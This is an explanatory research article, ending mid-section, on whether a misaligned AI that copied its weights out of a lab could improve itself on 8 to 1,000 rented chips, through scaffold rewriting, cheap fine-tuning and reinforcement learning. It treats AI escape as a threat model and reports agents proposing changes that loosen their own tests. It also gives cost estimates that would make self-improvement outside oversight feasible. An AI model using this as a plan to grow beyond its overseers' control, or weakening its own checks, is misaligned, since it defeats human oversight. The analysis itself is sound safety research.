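# Could a misaligned AI restricted to modest compute still improve itself?

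## What would it mean for an AI to improve itself on modest compute?

A misaligned AI is an AI system with goals that its makers did not intend. If such a system were running outside its makers' control, it might try to make itself more capable. AI companies make systems more capable using very large clusters of chips, and the question is whether a system with few chips could still improve itself. The processing capacity used for AI work is called compute. Researchers count it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP totals are so large that they are written in scientific notation, where 1e25 means a one followed by 25 zeros.

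An AI company's models normally run in data centres that the company controls and monitors. A misaligned system could end up elsewhere, for instance if it copied its own files to outside servers, or if a thief took the files and then lost control of them. It would then have only the hardware it could rent, steal or persuade someone to lend. "Modest compute" here means anything from one server with eight chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, to about 1,000 such chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, has costed training runs at about $2 per H100-hour. At that rate, eight chips cost about $140,000 a year and 1,000 cost about $17.5 million.

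A misaligned AI that stayed inside a laboratory, by contrast, would hardly be short of compute, because it would be working with the laboratory's own chips. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI helping to build its successors could corrupt all of them.

### Weights, training, inference and experiments

A modern AI model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that determine what the network does. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

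Running a trained model is called inference. An AI that does research uses inference compute for every plan it makes, every paper it reads and every line of code it writes. Research also takes experiments, which are trial runs that test an idea without producing the final model. A typical experiment trains one small network with a change and another without it, then compares the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training compute, experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs, any of which can become the bottleneck. It cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into training that never directly shaped a released model.

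Even a company with a million chips has to divide them among these uses. Dividing them is much harder on a small cluster, because each chip that runs the AI's own thinking is unavailable for tests. For example, a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, 80 per chip. Stored at 16 bits per number, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes and do not fit. At 8 bits they take up 405, which leaves about three chips' worth of memory for the model's working memory and any experiment run at the same time. To run a larger experiment, the AI would have to pause its own thinking.

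Modest hardware can run far more copies of a smaller model. NVIDIA, citing benchmarks from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that running GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with freely downloadable weights, costs about $0.09 per million tokens (pieces of words) on an H100, at 66 tokens a second for each user. If an H100 costs about $2 an hour, each chip would produce about 20 million tokens an hour, and one server could run several hundred copies of the model at once. This estimate combines a benchmark's cost with a rental price, so it is meaningful only to an order of magnitude. Still, a system on a few servers could do a lot of thinking even with very little compute for training.

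### From a better scaffold to a new model

There are several ways for an AI to improve itself. Roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, they are:

1. It rewrites its scaffold, the program around a model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a way to check its work. The weights stay the same, and the main cost is thinking time.

2. It adjusts its weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a small amount of data. Reinforcement learning is training that scores the model's own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely.

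3. It enlarges its weights, or merges them with those of another model, so that it can reuse what earlier training has already paid for.

4. It finds better algorithms for training or running networks.

5. It trains a successor model, from scratch or nearly so, which then takes over from it.

The order is approximate. A long run of reinforcement learning can use more compute than training a small new model, and testing an algorithmic idea may take a lot of compute even if coming up with it takes almost none.

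Researchers measure progress in training methods by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A better training method doesn't improve existing weights, so a system that discovers one twice as efficient gains nothing until it trains something with it. A better way of running models, by contrast, frees chips the same day.

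Methods of self-improvement also differ in how long they take. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that fine-tuning and similar changes take much less. However, the three-month estimate is for a company using its own large computing cluster.

### Gains that stop and gains that compound

Suppose an AI system's software gets 40% of the peak speed out of its chips. Better code could raise that to at most 100%, a 2.5-fold speedup, and then no further gain of this kind would be possible. Some improvements are limited in this way, though they may be large. Others also make the system better at finding the next improvement, and people worry that these could let an AI improve itself beyond human control.

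The worry goes back to I. J. Good (1965), who argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design an even better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that it is certain, because ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the work may stall for lack of an input that intelligence cannot supply. In their account, progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs such as labour and compute unchanged. If it raises the speed by less than 1%, each improvement still helps, but the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Acceleration driven by better software alone, on the same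 hardware, is called a software intelligence explosion.

People disagree about what this implies for a system with few chips. Some think progress is limited mainly by insight. They consider current training methods wasteful, and think a good enough researcher could find much better ones mostly by reasoning, using small tests as a check. Forethought estimates that a human's learning takes about 1e24 FLOP, which 100 H100s could perform in about ten months. This gives some indication of how wasteful current methods might be.

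Others see AI research as an experimental science. They expect most promising ideas to fail and doubt that anyone can tell which ones will without sizeable trial runs; even a good idea then needs a large training run to yield a better model. Cunningham and colleagues offer some support for this view, observing that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. But that progress happened while compute was growing fast, so it doesn't settle what a very capable researcher would do without that growth.

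### The budget

In its datasheet, NVIDIA lists the H100's speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations a second, in the 16-bit number format common in training. But it notes that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the numbers are zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, about 989 teraFLOPS.

Real training runs fall well short of a chip's peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 380 to 430 teraFLOPS from each H100 at different stages of training its 405-billion-weight model, or 38 to 43% of the peak. At 40%, one H100 does about 4e14 FLOP a second, or about 1.25e22 a year.

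The table includes two training runs for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP, and marks the estimate as low-precision. It estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP, the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026. The last three rows are the data centres that Epoch AI listed as having the most computing power in November 2026. Their size is measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

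| Hardware | FLOP a year at 40% of peak | Time for a GPT-4-sized run | Time for a Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 1.0e23 | 210 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 H100s | 1.25e24 | 17 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.25e25 | 20 months | 40 years |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle (818,000 H100-equivalents) | 1.0e28 | 18 hours | 18 days |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene (1,019,000) | 1.3e28 | 14 hours | 14 days |
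| Colossus 2 (1,475,000) | 1.8e28 | 10 hours | 10 days |

These times come from simple division. They assume that every chip trains around the clock and none is used to run the AI itself, which makes the small clusters look faster than they otherwise would. If half the chips went to inference, the times would double. Training in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles at twice the 16-bit speed, could then cut them by up to half.

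The Grok 4 column is the least certain. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, and warns that both this and its FLOP estimate depend largely on xAI's often vague public statements. Together, the two estimates imply that xAI got about 5.6e14 FLOP per second from each chip, noticeably more than Meta did. Dividing the 246 million hours by 1,000 chips gives 28 years instead of 40, so the run would take 1,000 chips decades by either figure.

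The table's figures for large data centres can be checked against an independent estimate. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. Epoch AI puts the largest site at that time at about 370,000 H100-equivalents, for which the table's method gives 18 runs a month, close to Lee's figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Epoch counts H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, so the last three rows will be somewhat off for chips whose ratio of 16-bit to 8-bit speed differs from the H100's. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also warns that many jobs can share a site, so a single run may not get all of its compute, and that about one in five of its power estimates is off by more than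 a factor of 1.4. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing rows that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

Grok 4's training compute may also understate what the leading companies now use. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that Anthropic's Mythos, an early 2026 model, took about 1e27 FLOP to train. At the table's rate, 1,000 H100s would need 80 years to do that, though the estimate assumes training in 8-bit numbers, which would shorten the time.

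Modest compute looks more useful when compared with what smaller models needed. Epoch puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, at 1.0e24 FLOP and that of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, from the same year, at 7.9e24, and treats both figures as known. With 1,000 H100s, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V2's would take about a month, and one the size of Qwen's between seven and eight months. On a single eight-chip server, they would take ten years and almost eighty. A system with 1,000 chips could therefore train a respectable model of two years ago with the methods of that time. A system with only eight could not train even that, and would have to improve itself in some way that takes less compute than training a new model.

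### Fixed compute is usually large compute

Most published analysis of self-improving AI holds compute fixed, meaning that no new chips arrive while the AI is improving itself. The fixed amount is usually large, because the chips already in place are those of an entire company. Forethought's central example of improvement through software is the full automation of research and engineering at the leading AI laboratories. Forethought gives roughly even odds that better software alone could keep progress accelerating, but those odds are for AI systems that can use a laboratory's hardware.

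Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic about 1.19 million, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five companies it covers, 615,000. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving customers. If the same split held in December, its researchers had the equivalent of some 870,000 H100s, almost 900 times the top of the modest range and over 100,000 times the bottom. Epoch estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so it could use runs of that size as experiments. A system with 1,000 chips would need all of them for 20 months to complete one.

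Mathematical models can obscure the difference between modest and abundant compute. In a common type of model, set out in Forethought's 2026 essay, the amount of AI research labour is L = C × A, where C is the compute used and A is how efficiently the AI uses it. Even if C is constant, growth in A can feed on itself, and the condition for this does not depend on the size of C. Cutting C by a factor of a thousand slows progress at any given level of efficiency by at most the same factor, but an explosion that happens in the model with a million chips also happens with a thousand. Taken literally, this would mean that restricting an AI to a small cluster delays an explosion but does not prevent it.

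There are two reasons to be wary of taking this simple model literally. First, a thousandfold slowdown turns a month into more than 80 years, so delay alone could be decisive in practice. Second, the model doesn't separately account for experiments or for training runs with a minimum useful size. If a new method's benefits appear only in runs of 1e24 FLOP, a laboratory can test it many times in a week, while a system with a single server would need ten years to test it once.

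Neither kind of analysis allows for new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues treat that as a separate loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which is used to buy more chips. A misaligned system might try something similar through fraud, theft or honest work, but if it succeeded, its compute would no longer be modest. While its compute stays modest, conclusions about a laboratory apply to it only to the extent that it can learn the same things from small experiments as from large ones, or that some improvements don't need a large training run.

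## How much can an AI gain while its weights stay the same?

A model can do better at a task without any change to its weights if it gets a better prompt, writes more before answering, or has a scaffold that makes better use of its answers. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call this inference refinement.

The simplest changes are to the prompt. A few solved examples show the model what kind of answer to give. Asking it to reason step by step helps because the model writes one token at a time and rereads what it has written, so later steps can use earlier results. Tools help with things the model does badly on its own. When the model writes a request for a calculator, a web search or a test run, the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt. Memory works similarly. The model can read only a limited amount of text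 at once, so the scaffold saves notes to a file and later adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a scaffold can sample many and choose among them by taking the most common answer, running tests, or having a model rate each one. In search, the scaffold applies the same idea to unfinished work by generating several possible next steps, scoring them, and continuing from the promising ones.

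Suppose a model solves a task on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the model succeeds on only one attempt in a thousand, that chance falls to about 10%, and if it never succeeds, more attempts don't help. A correct answer is also useful only if the scaffold can recognise it. Choosing the most common answer would often fail, because 95% of the answers are wrong.

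### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such techniques on a common scale. They measured each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute a model would have needed to do as well without the technique. They scored a model trained with compute C on a benchmark, first without the technique and then with it. They then estimated C′, the training compute the model would have needed to reach the higher score without the technique, and divided C′ by C.

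For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain was more than 20. The table lists some of the estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost per task |
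|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold with search and memory | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained verifier | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
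| Toolformer | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text | over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |

The last three techniques involve a little fine-tuning, so they do change the weights. But the fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training run, which is a large advantage for a system with few chips. By writing a better scaffold, such a system could get some of the benefit of a much larger training run within days.

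The estimates are rough, though. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from results in other papers, which often gave them only a lower bound. Each gain also applies to particular benchmarks, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance on most kinds of task. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator becomes much better at arithmetic but not at planning. We also can't simply multiply the gains together. Davidson and colleagues found some techniques that work well in combination, but left open how large the total gain could be and how it would change with larger models.

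### The price on a fixed cluster

Several of these techniques use far more inference, which reduces the number of tasks a system can do on fixed hardware. By the rough estimate given earlier, one eight-chip server running GPT-OSS-120B could produce about 160 million tokens an hour. If each attempt at a task takes a million tokens, the server can get through 160 tasks an hour with one attempt per task, but only 1.6 with 100 attempts per task. Making 100 attempts per task would cut a 1,000-chip cluster from 20,000 tasks an hour to 200, while a laboratory with a million chips could still get through 200,000.

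A system could reduce this extra compute by stopping as soon as an attempt passes a reliable test. If 5% of attempts succeed, it would need 20 attempts on average instead of 100. It could also sample repeatedly only on the few steps where a better answer matters most, such as finding a bug that blocks everything else. But it couldn't work at its highest level on everything at once, and this would limit a small system that needs many copies thinking in parallel much more than it would limit a laboratory.

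### A system that rewrites its own scaffold

People designed the techniques in the table, but models can also write scaffolds, since a scaffold is a program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on automated algorithm design, traces the idea of a program that improves its own code to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical system that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never available for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test.

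Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats the following loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.

2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its own code to add it.

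3. The system tests the resulting child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it faces about 50 more, and only the best go on to a larger test.

4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks, up from 20%. The underlying model remained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. In a separate run with OpenAI's o3-mini, the score on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

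The archive mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and always built on the latest working version, the SWE-bench score reached only 23%. Some changes that lowered the score at first later led to better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor to this system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do.

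Many of the improvements were practical. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it and to replace a few lines without rewriting the rest. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. This last change is repeated sampling with selection, so some of the gain probably came from using more inference compute on each task.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of such searches at more than $22,000. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent an eight-chip server for about two months, so one server could supply the computing needed. The actual computing time may have been less, because companies charge more for access to their models than the chips cost them.

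### Cheaper tests and better edits

Most of the cost goes into testing. Fu and colleagues found that writing a change cost about $0.12, while testing the changed agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost about $6. Their system, SIFT, first uses a model to compare the code of two agents and pick the one that looks better. Each comparison costs about $0.04, and each new agent goes through at most ten. SIFT combines the results into a ranking, which it uses to decide which agents to test first and which to develop further while the tests are still running.

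With o3-mini, SIFT raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 35.1%, beating the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. The paper lists the cost of this run as about $87 in one place and $150 in another. Three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. But the judge was a stronger model than o3-mini, so o3-mini did not improve itself unaided. Without a judge, the score reached 29.8%.

Another SIFT run is closer to what an isolated system could do. It used two Qwen models from Alibaba, both with freely downloadable weights. A 30-billion-weight model solved the coding tasks, and a 480-billion-weight model wrote the changes and judged them. The run cost $34 and raised the score from 20.0% to 31.1% in under seven hours. At 8 bits per weight, the two models together take up about 510 gigabytes, so they would fit on a single eight-chip server with 640 gigabytes of memory.

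*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent more information for its edits. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failed attempt and asked it to fix the cause. This system can also show the agent its attempts at two different tasks, or its own attempt beside another agent's attempt at the same task. These comparisons use existing logs, so they need no extra test runs.

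Comparing failed tasks might help by narrowing down the possible faults. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty. After a single failure, it could be any of the ten. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the fault must be in one of those two, and a random guess is five times as likely to be right. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this in a simplified model where the comparison doesn't change the editor's skill.

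In the paper's best result, a Qwen model with 35 billion weights went from 50.8% to 93.3% on the Polyglot coding benchmark through changes to its scaffold alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same scaffold. The Qwen model fits on one H100 with its weights stored at 8 bits each, so a small model with a good scaffold can do very well on this kind of coding exercise with very little hardware.

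### Better at tasks, or better at improving?

Higher coding scores are only indirect evidence that an agent has become better at making further improvements, which acceleration requires. Zhang and colleagues argue that editing a scaffold is itself a coding task, so a better coder should also be a better improver. They tested this by having the original agent write every change in a run. The best score reached 39%, compared with 50% when improved agents wrote the changes. The share of new agents that could still edit code was also lower, at 33% compared with 51%.

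This suggests that the agents became somewhat better at improving agents. But the two runs explored different agents, so the comparison mixes the improver's skill with the quality of the agents it had to work on. People wrote the rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive, and the system could not change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable.

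SIFT and the Mendel Gödel Machine offer less evidence on this point. Their main scores measure success on coding tasks, not whether a late agent writes better changes than an early one. Much of their advantage also comes from search methods that people designed.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and tries to raise the code's score, for example by training a better small model or finding a faster algorithm. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions score better on hidden data. Every agent gets the same amount of money per task, so a rewrite can't score better simply by using more inference.

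Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The research agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco AI, the company behind the work, had developed over two years scored 0.749. The new agent tried a wider range of approaches and replaced its long history of past attempts with a short summary, which made its prompts seven to fifty times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts free inference compute for other work, which is particularly valuable on a small cluster.

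The gains carried over to benchmarks not used in the search. On one based on programming contests, the score rose from 1,536 to 1,790, compared with 1,511 for Weco's own agent. On a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, it rose from 15.0% to 19.9%, but Weco's agent already scored 19.6%, so most of that gain was catching up with good human engineering.

During those eight days, Weco's own agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues then put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's agent. Each ran the loop three times for 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The runs ended at an average of 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with Weco's agent. The improved agent seemed to get there faster, in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion. So an agent that had become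 clearly better at AI research tasks was not measurably better at improving AI research agents.

Few other studies attempt this comparison. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and only 22% ran the whole loop more than once and tested the results. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better, but only four of them compared an earlier and a later improver on the same starting system with the same budget, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Recursion may still work, but a long list of papers with "self-improving" in the title is weak evidence that it does.

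### Where the gains run out

A scaffold can only use the abilities its model has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is limited by its underlying model, and suggest letting later versions retrain the model as well. The limit may still be well above a model's ordinary performance. In the programming contests, Google's cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the improved AIDE² scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting scaffold and the same $20 budget.

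Better models can also make scaffold improvements redundant. The best Polyglot scaffold from the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled o3-mini's score, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. On a benchmark of machine learning competitions, the improved AIDE² scaffold gave Claude Fable 5 no gain beyond noise. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than it gave the model it was developed with.

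Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a minimal scaffold, and AIDE² began with a stripped-down version of an existing agent, so an AI that already had a good scaffold would probably gain less. But an AI that escaped with its weights but without its scaffold would need to build a new one, and these experiments suggest it could do so quickly and cheaply.

### When a system checks its own work

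All of these systems depend on tests to tell good changes from bad ones. Even without cheating, chance can make the scores misleading. In one SIFT experiment on tasks done in a computer terminal, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search, compared with 14 for the starting agent. But over three runs of the full benchmark, it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent that the judge ranked highest had solved 18 tasks during the search and averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark.

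Systems may also weaken the tests. Fu and colleagues saw their system occasionally propose changes to the testing program, such as longer time limits or more retries, and had to block them. A misaligned AI working alone would have nobody to block such changes, so it could fool itself by accident.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ies what happens when a system writes its own tests. The researchers asked models to write programs that play Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model revised its program and the tests it used to judge that program, while the researchers separately measured the program's real performance.

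The models' own tests were a poor guide to how well their programs played. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote programs that scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests in all five games. But its Breakout program averaged 7.4 points, compared with 30.5 for a human player and 1.7 for random play, and its Seaquest program scored zero, worse than random play. Six of the seven models ended up with Pong programs that lost every point, though these programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the models' own tests.

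Guo and colleagues then added a hidden test that the models could not see or change. The system kept the old version if the new one was clearly worse, and the models learned only whether each new version was accepted or rejected. In Breakout, average real scores rose for all six models, from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5 and from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had only three runs, and results varied widely between them. Showing the models their hidden scores never helped and sometimes removed most of the benefit.

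*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a new version can be perfect in general. The proof uses a hypothetical version that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. The paper also constructs a series of updates that each raise the score on a limited test while lowering true performance. These are contrived worst cases, and they don't rule out tests that work well most of the time.

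A system on a few servers could give itself a hidden test by having one copy keep the test tasks from the copy that writes the changes. This is easiest for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether a program passes or a proof is valid. It would be much harder for skills such as running a long research project or judging whether people have noticed the system, where real results arrive slowly and mistakes may have serious consequences.

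## How much can cheap fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add?

A scaffold can only use abilities that a model already has, so a system would have to change its weights to go further. Training normally begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then use post-training, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and work through hard problems. Post-training can take very little compute, and small amounts of it sometimes raise test scores dramatically.

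### Learning from worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions with good answers, adjusting its weights to make each token of those answers more probable. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 H100-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per H100-hour. A single server with eight H100s could do it in under an hour.

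The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues then made the model think for longer by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait", which raised the score to 56.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the model's score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%, and to 59.6% with the extra thinking.

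The choice of examples made a large difference. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, dropped those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and selected 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave an AIME score of only 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000. Training on all 59,000 took 394 H100-hours, 56 times as much compute as the selected 1,000, and gave 53.3%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

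The 7 H100-hours don't include the compute used to make the examples. A Google Gemini model that scored 60.0% on the same exam wrote the solutions, so the Qwen model was learning from a stronger one. Only about 54% of the 1,000 solutions were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn a way of reasoning more than particular answers.

*m1* (2025) used a similar recipe for medical questions. Its 7-billion-weight model trained in minutes on eight H100s, and its 32-billion-weight model took a few hours on 16. Any of these runs would fit easily within the compute budget of a system with one server.

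### Training a small part of the model

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Chips that fine-tune all of a model's weights must store the weights, a gradient for each one (the direction in which to change it), and running averages that keep the changes steady. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, compared with one or two for running the model. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 terabytes, the memory of 81 H100s.

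Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, known as an adapter. A network's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

W′ = W + γBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B. Between them they contain r(d + k) numbers, while W contains d × k. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If r, the rank of the adapter, is 1, the adapter for this matrix has 8,192 numbers. At rank 16 it has 131,072, still less than 1% of the original.

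*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when every layer of the network had an adapter. It fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could store. LoRA is therefore well suited to teaching a model a particular skill or style of work, but it isn't a low-compute substitute for pretraining.

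LoRA reduces memory use more than it reduces computation. Full fine-tuning does three large multiplications for each weight matrix: one to run the model, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how to change the matrix. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller ones, so it uses slightly more than two-thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning.

The compute needed to fine-tune a model on a given text grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Repeating the s1 run on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take around 90 H100-hours, or around 60 with LoRA. One server could finish the LoRA run in about eight hours if everything fit in its memory. Fitting it is plausible at 8 bits per weight, since Thinking Machines finds that LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running the model.

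### Learning from checked answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs good answers to copy, but reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers. In maths, for example, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer.

In a common version of reinforcement learning, each attempt's weight in training is its score minus the average score for that problem, so attempts that beat the average become more likely. If the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong attempt gets −0.25. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 32 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 28% for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, but only 3% for one it solves 0.1% of the time.

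This kind of training conveys very little information. Thinking Machines estimates that each attempt provides about one bit, because the model learns only whether its answer was right. In one of its experiments, a model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which gives about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about 3 million numbers, more than enough to store those bits. Training only this adapter worked as well as full fine-tuning.

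In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The paper gives the starting score as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table, so the gain could be 15 points or less than four. Results on harder tests are clearer. Across six maths benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2%.

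Training so few numbers saves memory, but reinforcement learning still takes compute to generate solutions. In the GSM8K experiment, the model had to write four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, three times over, for a total of 90,000. Even so, the cost can be low for small models and short problems. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) combined LoRA with reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The best resulting model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of more than 20%. Training and evaluating it cost $9, enough to rent an H100 for four and a half hours.

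Training can also work with very few problems. Morris and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) as evidence that one problem is enough in some settings. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen maths problem also improved answers in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Agents that train other models

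In all of these experiments, people chose the data and the training method. A system improving itself would have to make those choices on its own. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark by Rank and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can do this. Each agent gets one H100, internet access and a small base model, and must raise the model's score on a named benchmark. It gets no training data or starter code, so it has to build the whole training process.

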